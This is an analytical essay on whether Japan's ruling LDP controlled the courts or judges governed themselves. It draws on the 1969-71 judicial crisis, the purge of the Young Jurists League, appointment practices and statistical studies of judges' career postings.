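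This is anticipatory compliance, which means doing what a superior wants without being told, because one expects reward or penalty. The judges need to know roughly what the superior wants and to believe that complying affects their prospects. They need not be cynical, or even think about it often.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen apply the same reasoning to Supreme Court appointments. In practice the prime minister mostly approves names that senior judges propose. In their 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen call this irrelevant, because the senior judges proposed only people they knew he would accept. They add that the bar and especially the universities leaned left for much of the period, so choosing on talent alone would regularly have produced left-wing nominees, yet the nominators never tried to appoint any. "Never" is too strong, since liberal justices held a majority on the Supreme Court in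 the late 1960s, but the claim fits the years after 1973 much better.

The butler comparison explains why a lack of visible orders proves little, but it is difficult to test for the same reason. Nobody would see any orders if the party controlled the courts perfectly, if it had no power over them, or if most judges agreed with it. This problem is called observational equivalence, which means that two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, so observing it cannot show which is correct.

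Ramseyer and Rasmusen accept that a prime minister who never intervened might have lacked the power to. They think this unlikely in Japan, because the prime minister had full power to choose a Chief Justice who would enforce his preferences. This power shows that the party could have controlled the courts, but not that it did. Occasions when judges openly defied the party are more informative, because a party in control would have had to act. The most important began in the late 1960s.

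### The crisis of 1969 to 1971

In *Reserved Seats on Japan's Supreme Court*, Repeta describes how protests and strikes turned the LDP against judges. As demonstrators fought the police in the late 1960s, several trial courts acquitted people the police had arrested, and some judges held that the police had applied the local rules on demonstrations unconstitutionally. In August 1968 the LDP used one of its publications to call for an attack on "biased judgments". Two months later the cabinet minister responsible for the police complained that courts were detaining too few protesters.

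The Supreme Court had already angered the party over strikes by public employees. The law barred government workers from striking and made it a crime to incite a strike. Prosecutions under these laws mattered politically because the unions were close to the Socialists and other opposition parties. On 26 October 1966, in a case about Tokyo postal workers, the Court held that the constitution's protection of workers' rights also covered government employees. It allowed criminal penalties only in extreme cases, such as violence or severe harm to the public. Kazuto Ishida, a justice known for defending law and order, dissented.

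At the end of 1968 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had to choose a new Chief Justice. A leading candidate was Jiro Tanaka, a scholar of administrative law and an intellectual leader of the Court's liberals. By some accounts Sato favoured him, but opinion in the administration then turned towards Ishida. Some observers credit a December visit to Sato by Tokutaro Kimura, a former justice minister and close associate of Ishida. Sato noted in his diary that Ishida had the prosecutors' support and was a master of kendo. The Cabinet appointed Ishida on 11 January 1969. This is good evidence for the first step in Ramseyer and Rasmusen's argument, because the government passed over a liberal for a man whose votes on the disputed question it already knew.

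Ishida's appointment did not immediately give the party control of the Court. On 25 March the justice minister suggested that the Diet use its power over the courts' budget to change judges' attitudes. On 2 April the Court extended its protection of strikers to other national and local government employees. Repeta puts the vote in one of these cases, on the Tokyo teachers' union, at eleven to four, with Ishida again dissenting. On 11 April a court in Fukuoka acquitted students who had clashed with riot police over the visit of an American aircraft carrier.

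On 22 April Kakuei Tanaka, the LDP's secretary general and a future prime minister, announced that the party would set up a committee to investigate judges. All fifteen justices met the next day and issued a rare public statement. They warned that any interference in personnel matters or pending cases would be a severe problem, and they promised to defend the Court's independence.

The LDP was openly pressing its wishes through press conferences and threats, and the Court was resisting in public, even though LDP cabinets had appointed almost all of its justices. Before 1969, the party had either paid little attention to the justices' politics or misjudged them.

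### The Hiraga letter

A lawsuit over a missile base then worsened the dispute. On 7 July 1969 the agriculture ministry cancelled the protected status of a forest at Naganuma, on the northern island of Hokkaido, so that the military could build the base there. The same day, 173 local residents sued, arguing that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, violated Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war and forbids Japan to maintain armed forces. The case went to a panel of the Sapporo District Court headed by Shigeo Fukushima, a member of the YJL.

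Kenta Hiraga, the court's chief judge, had no part in the case, but in August he left Fukushima a private letter that gave his view of the constitutional issues and urged him to rule for the government. On 22 August Fukushima's panel issued a temporary order blocking the base. Fukushima meanwhile sent copies of the letter to other judges to ask whether he should disclose it. One copy reached a journalist, and the letter became public in mid-September. A conference of judges gave Hiraga a "severe warning" after a debate that lasted into the early morning, and within a week he had a new post in Tokyo.

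Members of the public on the left then asked the Diet to impeach Hiraga, and those on the right asked it to impeach Fukushima. Yanase's *Political Threats to Judicial Independence in Post-war Japan* reports that on 19 October 1970 the Diet's impeachment committee declined to impeach Hiraga because it regarded his letter as advice from a senior colleague to a junior one, though it called his conduct regrettable and said he had exceeded his authority. The committee found Fukushima at fault for letting confidential material reach the press and suspended his impeachment, a middle course between sending him to trial and clearing him. A week later the Sapporo High Court gave Fukushima a formal warning. He announced his resignation, complaining that the courts had bowed to the government, but changed his mind two days later.

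The LDP-controlled committee was harder on the judge who exposed the interference than on the judge who had interfered. Its decisions do not show that the party was behind the letter. The legal scholar Odanaka conjectured that Hiraga's superiors had sent him to Sapporo to influence the Naganuma case, but this is unconfirmed. On the butler view, Hiraga needed no instructions, because any chief judge would have known what the government wanted. He may equally have believed that his junior colleague was about to make a serious legal mistake.

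Fukushima did not back down, and on 7 September 1973 he held the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that he could have avoided the question by using any of several doctrines of administrative law. A higher court overturned his judgment in 1976. After he spent a period in Tokyo, the Secretariat sent him to small cities in the northeast. By 1989, when he was 59, he had spent twelve consecutive years in provincial family courts, and he resigned after complaining in a national newspaper that the Secretariat had ruined his career. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the Secretariat treated him badly, but they do not base their argument on him, because one disappointing career could also come from bad luck or mediocre work.

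### The League's members and Judge Miyamoto

About 280 young lawyers, about ten of them judges, founded the Young Jurists League in 1954 to promote the ideals of the new constitution. By the late 1960s several hundred judges belonged to the League, and many conservatives regarded it as an arm of the Communist Party. In 1969 a conservative group published its membership list in a book called *Osorubeki saiban* ("Fearsome Trials"), and late that year other publications reported that many of Japan's judges were leftists.

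The leaders of the courts began with their own offices. Ten of the fifteen assistant judges working in the Supreme Court's administration turned out to be members, and all ten left the League in January 1970 under pressure from senior judges. Their presence there suggests that the Secretariat had not been screening out left-wing judges before the list appeared, since it reserved such jobs for people it thought promising. Other steps followed:

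- In February 1970 the LDP formally adopted a proposal denouncing the League's judges as biased.
- On 1 April 1970 the Supreme Court refused to appoint three graduates of the Legal Training and Research Institute as judges. Two of them were members.
- On 8 April 1970 Kishi, the Secretary General, said publicly that judges should avoid political organisations. He joined the Supreme Court a year later.
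- In early May 1970 Chief Justice Ishida said that extreme militarists, anarchists and open communists were unsuitable as judges.
- In July 1970 the Diet's impeachment committee received a request to impeach 214 judges whom the petitioners suspected of belonging to the League. The committee wrote to each of them to ask, and 142 replied. In 1972 it decided to impeach none of them.

At the LDP's annual meeting in January 1971, members again called for action against the judges. In March the Supreme Court declined to nominate Yasuaki Miyamoto, an assistant judge at the Kumamoto District Court and a League member, for a second ten-year term. It denied that his membership was the reason, but such refusals were extremely rare. It also turned away seven graduates seeking judgeships who belonged to the League or supported it. Nearly all the judges who were still in the League then resigned from it.

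Very few people lost a job in these two years, but several hundred judges changed their behaviour. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think career incentives work this way because, when the Secretariat controls every judge's next posting, one refusal can be enough to warn the rest. Judges who left the League quickly could still do well. Masao Fujii resigned as soon as the controversy broke out, and he later became chief judge of the Osaka High Court and a Supreme Court justice.

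There is stronger evidence that the party wanted these measures than that it directed them. Its leaders had threatened the judges openly for more than a year, and Ishida, the Chief Justice they had chosen, did what they were demanding. But senior judges carried out the measures, and Ishida shared the politicians' opinions. Haley reads the episode as the courts defending themselves against a worse attack from outside.

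### The reversal of the strike rulings

The party also got the result it wanted on strikes, but not until 1973. When Yoshimi Iimura, a former attorney, retired in 1971, Sato's Cabinet broke with the custom of replacing a justice with someone from the same profession and appointed a prosecutor, Buichi Amano, who took office on 21 May. Eleven of the fifteen justices retired and were replaced during Ishida's four years and four months as Chief Justice. Attorneys and professors together held seven seats at the start of his term and five at the end, while prosecutors and other officials went from two to four.

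On 25 April 1973 the new Court abandoned its approach of 1966 and 1969. The case concerned leaders of an agriculture ministry union who had called members to a rally during working hours in 1958. The Court held, by eight votes to seven, that the government could prosecute even minor breaches of the ban on strikes. The Cabinet, by then led by Kakuei Tanaka, immediately praised the ruling and warned union leaders of severe measures if they broke the law. In November 1974 the Court went further and upheld a complete ban on political activity by national government employees. One defendant had put up six election posters while off duty.

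The liberal justice Jiro Tanaka resigned in the spring of 1973, three years before he had to retire, and a former head of the government's legislation bureau took his seat. Another liberal justice, an Osaka attorney, had retired in January. The bar federation customarily supplied a list of candidates for an attorney's seat, but this time the Cabinet rejected all nine and appointed a conservative attorney of its own choice.

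The Cabinet's rejection of the list supports Ramseyer and Rasmusen's claim that a prime minister can safely approve the names he receives. Once a Cabinet has refused an entire list, future nominators know what to avoid, and it may not need to refuse another for a long time. The eight-to-seven vote also shows how much a single appointment could matter. The party changed the law on strikes without passing a statute, removing a justice or, as far as anyone has shown, speaking to one about the case.

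Press reports that Repeta cites fit their account less well. According to these reports, Ishida had enough influence over appointments to block the Cabinet's preferred candidates in favour of his own associates, which would mean he was not simply carrying out the Cabinet's wishes. Repeta nevertheless describes the change in the Court's membership as a deliberate decision by Ishida and the LDP cabinets, who wanted the same outcome. Because they agreed, the crisis does not show who would have prevailed in a disagreement.

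### The Sunagawa contacts

An earlier case shows that contacts between a Chief Justice and a government with a stake in the case could remain secret for decades. In July 1957 demonstrators protesting the expansion of an American air base at Sunagawa, in western Tokyo, entered the base. On 30 March 1959 the Tokyo District Court acquitted the defendants, ruling that Article 9 did not permit American forces in Japan. The case went directly to the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Kotaro Tanaka (not the liberal justice Jiro Tanaka). In December the Court reversed the acquittals and held that judges should not settle highly political questions such as the security treaty with the United States. Muraoka, in *Independence on the Bench*, sees this ruling as the source of a lasting reluctance among Japanese judges to examine what the government does.

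In 2008 Japan Press Weekly (2008), an outlet close to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the researcher Shoji Niihara had obtained fourteen telegrams about the case from the US National Archives. Douglas MacArthur II, the American ambassador, had sent thirteen of them to Washington. Accounts of what passed between him and the Chief Justice differ:

- Muraoka writes that the ambassador, on orders from Washington, repeatedly pressed Kotaro Tanaka to reverse the district court. He adds that the cables contain the justices' opinions, the progress of their deliberations and the expected ruling.
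- Martin, in *U.S. Interference in Japanese Constitutional Case*, is more careful about a telegram recounting their private talks. The ambassador tried to find out when the Court would rule, and the telegram apparently does not record that he asked for a reversal. Martin finds it hard to believe that he kept his government's view to himself.
- Watching America's *The Supreme Court and the US Military*, a translation of a 2014 Japanese newspaper editorial, has the Chief Justice sharing information about the trial with American diplomats.

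In all three accounts, the Chief Justice privately discussed a pending case with a representative of a government that wanted a particular result. Three of the former defendants and the daughter of a fourth cited these contacts when they asked for a retrial in June 2014. They argued that the Chief Justice had violated their right to a fair trial (Japan Times, 2014).

The telegrams are weak evidence of LDP control. The contacts were with the United States, although the LDP government also wanted the treaty upheld. Kotaro Tanaka was already Chief Justice in 1951, four years before the LDP was founded, so the party had not chosen him. He may not have needed persuading either. In 1955 he had told judges to ignore "the noise of the public" during controversial trials, and left-wing lawyers had tried to have him impeached for his attitude towards them.

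The telegrams weaken one argument against party control, which is that no LDP leader is known to have discussed a pending case with a Chief Justice. The conversations they record came to light only after nearly fifty years and a search of a foreign archive, so the lack of a known conversation with an LDP leader is poor evidence that none took place.

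## The case that judges governed themselves

Nobody has found an order from an LDP leader telling a judge how to decide a case. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the party did not need to give one, but Haley thinks politicians left the judges alone. Haley describes the courts as an autonomous bureaucracy in which senior judges recruit, post and promote junior ones. He ranks Japan's judges among the most honest, competent and politically independent in the world.

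He is writing about the courts as an organisation. He says that individual judges in Japan are not free from control by their seniors, who monitor them for thirty or forty years. He finds the same arrangement in Japan's large companies and ministries, but in the United States only in the armed forces. Courts can be free of politicians and still punish a judge for a ruling that senior judges dislike, so the independence of individual judges is a separate question.

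### Who picks the judges

The law lets the Cabinet choose Supreme Court justices from a very large pool, but Haley argues that cabinets have left the choice to the legal professions. His main example is Ryohachi Kusaba, who became Chief Justice in February 1990. Two months earlier the outgoing Chief Justice, Kyoichi Yaguchi, had visited Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu to tell him whom the senior judges had chosen, and Kaifu did not object. An official told Japanese reporters that politicians would have had no idea who the candidates were and no way of finding out. Haley says every Chief Justice since 1962 has taken office in a similar way.

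Many justices had also held senior posts in their professions before joining the Court. Between 1947 and 2002, 48 career judges joined, and 43 of them were heading one of four high courts at the time, including 20 in Tokyo. Of the 39 practising lawyers who had served on the Court, 19 had been presidents or vice-presidents of bar associations. Haley infers that the leaders of each profession decide who is eligible.

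Changes of government did not disturb the pattern. The Hosokawa and Murayama cabinets appointed nine justices between 1993 and 1995, and the only new thing Haley sees in these appointments is that they included the first woman on the Court. Murayama, a Socialist, made Toru Miyoshi Chief Justice, although an LDP cabinet had first put him on the Court. This continuity is weak evidence that senior judges had not been proposing names to suit the LDP. Hosokawa's cabinet lasted less than nine months and Murayama governed in coalition with the LDP, so the judges had little reason to propose different names.

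Cabinets have even less say over lower-court judges. Daniel Foote, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, recounts in *The Supreme Court and the Push for Transparency in Lower Court Appointments* (2011) that an early American draft of the constitution would have given the government at least four candidates for each vacancy, and a later draft at least two. In practice, the Supreme Court sends the Cabinet a list with one more name than there are posts and puts red circles beside the names it wants.

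Two episodes from the crisis years do not fit Haley's description. Prime Minister Sato seems to have weighed two candidates for Chief Justice in 1968 before choosing the conservative Ishida, and in 1973 the Cabinet rejected the bar federation's whole list for a vacant seat. Haley concedes that the lawyers' seats leave the most room for politics, because the bar has many candidates and a progressive tradition, and he suggests that a study of those appointments might support a claim of political control.

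The Cabinet therefore followed the custom of accepting nominees in ordinary years but broke it when the party cared enough. This fits Ramseyer and Rasmusen's account, except that the nominators did not always anticipate the party's wishes, since the Cabinet had to reject the bar's list.

### Why politicians might stay out

The American officials who drafted the constitution expected some political control of the courts. Charles Kades, who led the drafting committee, warned in 1946 that the proposed Supreme Court might become a "judicial oligarchy". The drafters responded by having the Cabinet appoint judges and letting voters dismiss justices. Haley thinks the oligarchy developed anyway, although judges have too little coercive power for it to be dangerous.

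Haley traces the courts' autonomy to a dispute in 1948. A committee of the upper house began investigating criminal cases in which it thought district courts had been too lenient. The Supreme Court protested that the Diet had no authority to review findings of fact or sentences, and the affair ended there. Haley calls this the first and only open attempt by a political branch to influence the courts. That claim is hard to reconcile with the LDP's threats of 1969 or the impeachment committee's letters to suspected League members in 1970.

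Haley attributes the politicians' restraint to public trust. In a 1995 newspaper poll, people were five times as likely to trust the courts as the Diet. He reasons that voters would not let distrusted politicians interfere with trusted judges, and that senior judges know this and guard the courts' reputation. Judges still led, but by a smaller margin, in a 2019 poll that Yanase cites, scoring 3.3 out of 5 for trust against 2.5 for members of the Diet, though the two polls used different measures. However, the LDP stayed in office for more than twenty years after openly threatening judges, so voters do not seem to have punished it much.

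Japanese judges mostly deserve their reputation for honesty. Haley says they do not take bribes, and he knows of only one convicted of accepting a favour, a round of golf from a lawyer. Yanase is less generous and finds conduct close to bribery in a few cases. By his count, the impeachment court has tried eight judges in seventy years and removed seven. One of them, in 1956, had signed blank warrants and let his staff issue them as they pleased. Seven removals is very few for a judiciary of more than 2,000, but honest judges can be politically dependent, so the record is weak evidence about party control.

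### The crisis as self-defence

Haley accepts that senior judges purged the Young Jurists League, but he treats the purge as the judges' own decision. He writes that they feared the young radicals who had come into the courts from the student movement and "began to weed the judicial garden". The Secretariat left Miyamoto off the reappointment list, and the Cabinet approved the list as usual. Other judges linked to the League got remote postings or saw younger colleagues promoted ahead of them, and some resigned.

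Haley thinks other accounts miss two consequences of the purge. First, more than a third of Japan's judges openly protested against Miyamoto's removal, and the Secretariat learned that refusing reappointment provoked too much opposition. It turned instead to postings and promotions, which caused no public outcry. Second, the courts gained more freedom. In the 1970s judges made new policy on industrial pollution and overturned precedents on economic freedom, the allocation of parliamentary seats and the punishment of people who killed a parent. He suggests that they could do so without interference because the purge had convinced the public that the courts were free of ideology.

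In *Why Has Judicial Review Failed in Japan?* (2011), David Law, a scholar of law and political science, gives reasons to doubt how much those rulings constrained the government. He notes that the Diet took nearly two decades to repeal the provision on killing a parent. The government also failed for decades to comply with the rulings on parliamentary seats, and the Court declined to order a remedy. The LDP could therefore safely ignore decisions that the judges were free to announce.

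The timing also counts against the self-defence reading. Senior judges had filled most of the junior posts in their own administration with League members, which they would hardly have done if they had feared the League themselves. They acted only after outsiders made the membership a public issue and the LDP began its threats.

Haley's reading is compatible with outside pressure, because in it the judges were defending themselves against an attack. But they defended themselves by doing what their attackers demanded. It made little difference to a League judge in a branch office whether the Secretariat had sent him there to please the LDP or to keep the party from interfering.

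### Common ground

The two sides agree that the Secretariat manages careers closely and that the courts reach cautious, conservative results. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1997), in *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes*, found strong evidence that the system rewards the most able and productive judges. Haley cites this finding in support of his own view. In their later work on managed courts, Ramseyer and Rasmusen praise the uniform and predictable law such a system produces and call its political drawbacks "trivial" because few cases involve politics.

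Haley disagrees with Ramseyer and Rasmusen about whose preferences the Secretariat enforced. He says he would not contest their claim if it named "senior judges and most Japanese" instead of the LDP.

Haley also concedes that the Cabinet's power over appointments gives politicians a constant opportunity to intervene, that this makes senior judges more vigilant, and that judges in sensitive cases know it. This is close to the anticipatory compliance that Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe. The remaining difference is that Ramseyer and Rasmusen think judges anticipate the party's wishes, while Haley thinks they anticipate a loss of public trust that might lead politicians to intervene.

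Frank Upham, a specialist in Japanese law at New York University, reviewed the debate in 2005 in *Political Lackeys or Faithful Public Servants?* In the *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the Supreme Court, Law (2011) quotes Upham's judgement that even readers used to career judiciaries will be surprised by the "personnel manipulation and unrelenting supervision" in Japan. Upham's description is harsher than Haley's language of mentoring, but it leaves open whom the supervision served.

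In later work, Upham argues that Japanese judges have made more new rules in employment and family law than American federal judges have, but leave politicians free to change them. He calls this "stealth activism". It supports Haley's picture of judges with policies of their own, but a party that cared about only a few subjects would also tolerate it. Upham (2023) warns that judges whom the public cannot name may still have strong political preferences. Yet he thinks Japan fits the idea of the rule of law much better than the United States does (*In Search of a Rule of Law Model*), though he denies that this makes its judges better in any abstract sense.

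### What could count against party control

Haley's main objection is that the theory of the silent butler is "almost impossible to prove or disprove". The reply that silence proves nothing is correct, but it doesn't support Ramseyer and Rasmusen's case either.

Suppose a reader initially thinks party control and judicial self-government are equally likely. To use invented numbers, researchers might find no orders from the party 90 per cent of the time if it were in control, and 99 per cent of the time if the judges governed themselves. Finding none would then lower the probability of party control from 50 per cent to about 48. Under any reasonable numbers, finding no orders lowers that probability only slightly, if at all.

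The theory can still fail in other ways. Each of these findings would count against it:

- Judges who ruled against the LDP later had careers as good as those of comparable colleagues.
- Judges who defied Supreme Court precedent in the LDP's favour suffered as much as those who defied it at the party's expense.
- Senior judges repeatedly proposed justices whom the LDP disliked, and the Cabinet appointed them.
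- A rival party held office for many years and received the same kind of nominees.

The third finding is partly true of the 1960s, when LDP cabinets appointed justices who formed a liberal majority and ruled for the unions. The party was either not controlling the Court then or controlling it badly. Haley's charge therefore applies to the butler argument taken alone, but Ramseyer and Rasmusen's wider claim, that judges were penalized for ruling against the party, can be tested.

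Haley thinks Ramseyer and Rasmusen chose their cases badly. He asks for a test that uses cases in which the LDP wanted something that senior judges and most voters did not. For example, Ramseyer and Rasmusen count a ruling against the ban on door-to-door election canvassing as a ruling against the LDP, because the ban presumably helped well-known incumbents. Haley answers that most voters probably did not want politicians at their doors either, and that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld the ban. A judge who struck it down defied the party, the public and the Court, so a poor posting afterwards could have been a response to defying any of the three.

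The lower-court rulings against the American bases and the Self-Defense Forces are better examples, as Haley admits. He follows the careers of the six judges who issued them, three in each case. The Secretariat dismissed none of them and nominated for reappointment every judge whose term expired while he was still on the bench. One resigned three years after his ruling, for unknown reasons. Fukushima's two colleagues in the missile-base case had average or better postings, unlike Fukushima. Perhaps they had secretly voted against him, or perhaps the Secretariat blamed only the presiding judge, but six careers are too few to tell.

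### A justice's view from inside

Tokiyasu Fujita, a professor of administrative law, sat on the Supreme Court from 2002 to 2010. He had studied under Jiro Tanaka, the liberal justice who resigned in 1973, and arrived expecting a rigid, conservative court. In *The Supreme Court of Japan* (2011), Fujita reports that he found his colleagues more liberal and moderate than their reputation suggested.

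He rejects several of the critics' inferences from the rules. Justices join the Court in their sixties, he writes, because promotion among judges, prosecutors and lawyers depends partly on seniority, and appointing a much younger justice would upset that order. During his tenure the Court refused to reappoint judges only if they conspicuously lacked legal knowledge, skill in managing cases or common sense in dealing with colleagues. He also recalls suggesting a research committee to help trial judges interpret a revised statute on suing the government. An official turned the idea down because it might look as if the Supreme Court were imposing its own interpretation on trial judges.

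Fujita also concedes that the ruling party may at least have appeared to control the Court in the cases about government employees, and that the courts once reacted excessively against the left. He accepts that personality and cooperativeness affect promotion, and that a judge's politics may count if they are extreme in either direction. This last point matters because senior judges decide what is extreme. In 1970 Chief Justice Ishida called extremists of both kinds unsuitable, but in practice only the left lost members.

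Fujita writes that the justices defer to the Diet because voters elect its members but not the justices. He therefore predicts that the Court would defer to a progressive majority as it does to the LDP, and would strike down few of its laws. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's account allows for more conflict, at least until the new majority had replaced the justices.

His testimony is first-hand, but it has limits. He was defending an institution he had served, and he served on the Court three decades after the purge. He also says he never worked in the Secretariat and can only guess how it judges people.

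### Secrecy about personnel decisions

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Fujita's confidence is justified, because the Supreme Court does not explain why it promotes or rejects particular judges. Foote thinks that if Ramseyer and Rasmusen had not begun collecting data on judges' careers, the debate over judicial independence might have gone on forever, with critics offering anecdotes and the Court staying silent. The Court has not publicly answered their work either.

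Even the justices see little of the process they formally control. Foote quotes the memoirs of Shigeo Takii, a justice from 2002 to 2006, who could not recall the justices ever revising a proposal from the Secretariat. Takii explained that they lacked the information to object, and that it seemed irresponsible to reopen matters that had gone through many stages. This supports Ramseyer and Rasmusen's claim that a few administrators have the real power. It also fits Haley's view, since those administrators are judges.

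In 2001 a government reform council called for more openness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court set up a commission to review candidates for appointment and reappointment. When Foote wrote, six of its eleven members came from outside the practising legal profession, though one of the six was a former justice. The Court has reportedly always followed the commission's advice.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Withdrew |
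|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant judges, first seven years | 770 | 44 | 33 |
| Reappointments, first seven years | 1,277 | 29 | 8 |

In the fifteen years before the reform, the Court rejected only 9 of more than 1,400 applicants for a first post. Between 1970 and 2002 it refused reappointment to three judges. Foote warns against concluding from such figures that the new system is stricter, because the Court used to tell weak candidates privately not to apply, and those cases were not recorded. According to *Administrative Control of Japanese Judges* (Miyazawa 1991), about half of each year's recruits had left for private practice by retirement age. Nobody outside the courts knows how many of them left because a senior judge advised it.

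The commission did not make the reasons public. In 2004 fourteen former trainees asked it for clearer standards. An official replied that creating a commission with outside members had already made the process more transparent, and the chair largely agreed. In 2009 a bar journal listed reasons why the commission seemed to reject judges, including case backlogs, arrogance towards litigants, misconduct and illness. The list named no individuals, but the commission called the article deplorable because it might suggest a leak.

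Nothing on that list is political, which is consistent with Fujita's account. But the article covered only the years after 2003, and the bar federation said it rested partly on conjecture. Secrecy alone can also influence judges. A judge who never learns why he got a disappointing posting may suspect that a past ruling was the reason and be more careful next time, even if the real reason was only his case backlog.

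### Explanations without party orders

Scholars have also explained the courts' caution without relying on either the LDP's wishes or the judges' autonomy. They start from how few laws the Supreme Court has struck down. David Law counted eight in more than sixty years, while Germany's constitutional court struck down over 600 and the US Supreme Court about 900 in a similar period. Only 262 of the American laws were acts of Congress, which are the fairer comparison because Japan has no states, but that is still more than thirty times Japan's total.

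Law interviewed seven current or former justices, lower-court judges, and the Supreme Court's research judges. Several of the judges disliked the LDP and thought it corrupt, but they felt a duty to preserve stability and had been reluctant to hinder the officials who had delivered Japan's postwar growth. This suggests loyalty to government, whichever party is in power. Law thinks such loyalty would also predict deference in the late 1960s, when judges with the same background defied the LDP over strikes.

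He instead considers institutional causes, including the Secretariat's discipline over judges and the exchange of staff between the courts and the Ministry of Justice, which represents the state in court. He concludes that the Supreme Court will not use judicial review more vigorously until it depends less on the bureaucracy for people and resources, which implies that electing a different party would change little.

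A more innocent explanation is that the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, an office of government lawyers, examines bills before they reach the Diet. Fujita says it removes many, if not all, of the blatantly unconstitutional provisions, which leaves the Court with less to strike down. He compares the Bureau to prosecutors, who win convictions in about 99 per cent of their cases partly because they drop weak ones.

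The Bureau is probably part of the reason there are so few rulings against statutes. But the Supreme Court has also seldom held officials' actions unconstitutional, and the Bureau could not have corrected most of those actions in advance because they are not bills. The Bureau also serves the Cabinet, and five of the twelve former government officials who joined the Supreme Court up to 2003 had headed the Bureau or a similar office in the Diet. A justice who spent a career approving the government's bills may be slow to find fault with them later.

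Finally, judges and voters may simply have agreed with the LDP. Haley points out that the public accepted the Self-Defense Forces but opposed changing Article 9, and that the Supreme Court accommodated both views by refusing to strike down the forces. Some judges Law interviewed also said they reflected mainstream opinion.

Law objects that other judges described themselves and their colleagues as out of touch with ordinary people. He also doubts that the public would have rejected nearly every constitutional claim, including that of a Christian widow who tried to stop a veterans' group from enshrining her husband's spirit in a Shinto shrine. The strike cases add a third difficulty, because the Supreme Court's change of membership explains its 1973 reversal better than a change in public opinion does.

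The explanations can be true together, but each makes at least one prediction that sets it apart:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Party control | Judges suffer for rulings that hurt the LDP, even if senior judges and voters do not object |
| Self-government by judges | Judges suffer for defying senior judges and precedent, even if the ruling helps the LDP |
| Dependence on the bureaucracy | Courts favour the ministries under any party, until they have their own staff and money |
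| Vetting of bills | Courts strike down few statutes but rule against officials as often as courts elsewhere |
| Agreement with voters | Rulings change when public opinion changes, even if the LDP's position does not |

Career records can test the first two predictions, but after 1973 the Supreme Court and the LDP agreed on most disputed questions, so a judge could seldom defy one without defying the other. The strike cases of the late 1960s are more useful because, from October 1966, a trial judge who acquitted a striking postal worker was following the Supreme Court and angering the LDP. Such a judge should have been penalized if the party controlled the courts, but not if judges governed themselves. The comparison is clearest before Ishida became Chief Justice in January 1969, because after that a judge who followed precedent could displease both the party and the head of the courts.

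## What the career records of judges show

Ramseyer and Rasmusen did not test the strike rulings of the late 1960s separately. They gathered rulings from several other disputes and compared the judges' postings before and after they ruled.

Critics of the courts had already collected individual stories. Haruhiko Abe held the ban on door-to-door election canvassing unconstitutional in 1968, and by 1990 he had spent eleven years in branch offices. Masato Hirayu made the same ruling in 1979, and by 1990 he had spent eight years in branch offices and ranked in the bottom 8 per cent of the judges who had started with him. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think such stories, like Fukushima's, prove little on their own.

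A single disappointing posting is weak evidence of how a judge's career will turn out. In 1961 the Secretariat sent Katsuya Onishi to Hakodate, a port in the far north, while Masakazu Kuwamori, who had started the same year, sat on the high court in Sendai. But Onishi joined the Supreme Court thirty years later, and Kuwamori retired as chief judge of a provincial district court.

### Turning postings into data

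The studies rely on three published sources. The first is a book, compiled by a lawyers' association, that lists every posting of the judges who trained after the war. The second is a commercial database that holds most of the published court opinions. The third is *Osorubeki saiban*, the 1969 book that exposed the Young Jurists League (YJL), which contains a membership list copied from the League's newsletter.

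To decide which postings were desirable, Ramseyer and Rasmusen asked Japanese observers and studied the most successful careers. They found 25 judges who had become Supreme Court justices or presidents of high courts. On average, these judges had spent 52 per cent of their careers in Tokyo, 17 per cent in the Secretariat and 4 per cent in branch offices. Judges who started in 1965 averaged 23 per cent in Tokyo, under 1 per cent in the Secretariat and 15 per cent in branch offices.

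In their 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen measured a judge's career in the ten years after a ruling in two ways. One is the share of that time spent in good posts, as a chief judge, a *sokatsu* judge or other administrator. The other is the share spent in branch offices, excluding the fairly popular one at Hachioji in suburban Tokyo. Most postings count as neither good nor bad.

They then had to separate the effect of a ruling from the effect of talent, for which they used several stand-ins:

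| Control | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Age on joining, or number of failed attempts at the entrance examination | Ability and drive |
| Degree from Tokyo or Kyoto University | Ability, and any help from fellow graduates |
| First posting at the Tokyo District Court | The Secretariat's early opinion of the judge |
| Published opinions per year | Productivity |
| Years since legal training | Seniority |
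| Good posts and branch offices in the ten years before the ruling | Anything else that had already affected the judge's career |
| YJL membership in 1969 | Political views |

Productivity might be a result of a posting as well as a cause, because a judge in a branch office hears fewer cases worth publishing. For the judges who started in 1965, Ramseyer and Rasmusen recalculated productivity without the years in branch offices. The new measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one, so the problem is probably small.

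The basic equation is

later posts = *a* + *B*₁ × ruling + *B*₂ × controls + *e*,

where *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient *B*₁ estimates how much the later careers of two judges would differ if they had ruled differently but were alike in every listed control. It cannot allow for a difference that is missing from the list. If judges who ruled against the government were also harder to work with, and this had not yet affected their postings, the equation would attribute the effect of their personality to their rulings.

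Many judges spend no time in branch offices, so Ramseyer and Rasmusen used tobit, a type of regression for outcomes that pile up at a limit. A tobit coefficient overstates the change in actual time, because a judge already at a limit cannot move past it. The estimates in years below roughly correct for this by multiplying the coefficient by the share of judges at neither limit.

### Ability and the League

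Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1997), in *Judicial Independence in a Civil Law Regime*, studied all 276 judges who joined the bench between 1961 and 1965 and were still serving in 1990. They scored each judge's posts in the 1980s from 0, for long service in a branch office, to 3, for at least three years in an administrative job. They also scored location from 0 to 3, with Tokyo highest.

The best first postings went to the youngest recruits and to graduates of the best universities. By the 1980s, a judge's university no longer had an independent effect, which counts against the popular belief that Tokyo University graduates favored one another. The number of opinions a judge published each year strongly predicted both post and location. A first posting in Tokyo did too, probably in part because the Secretariat had recognized ability that the other controls did not capture.

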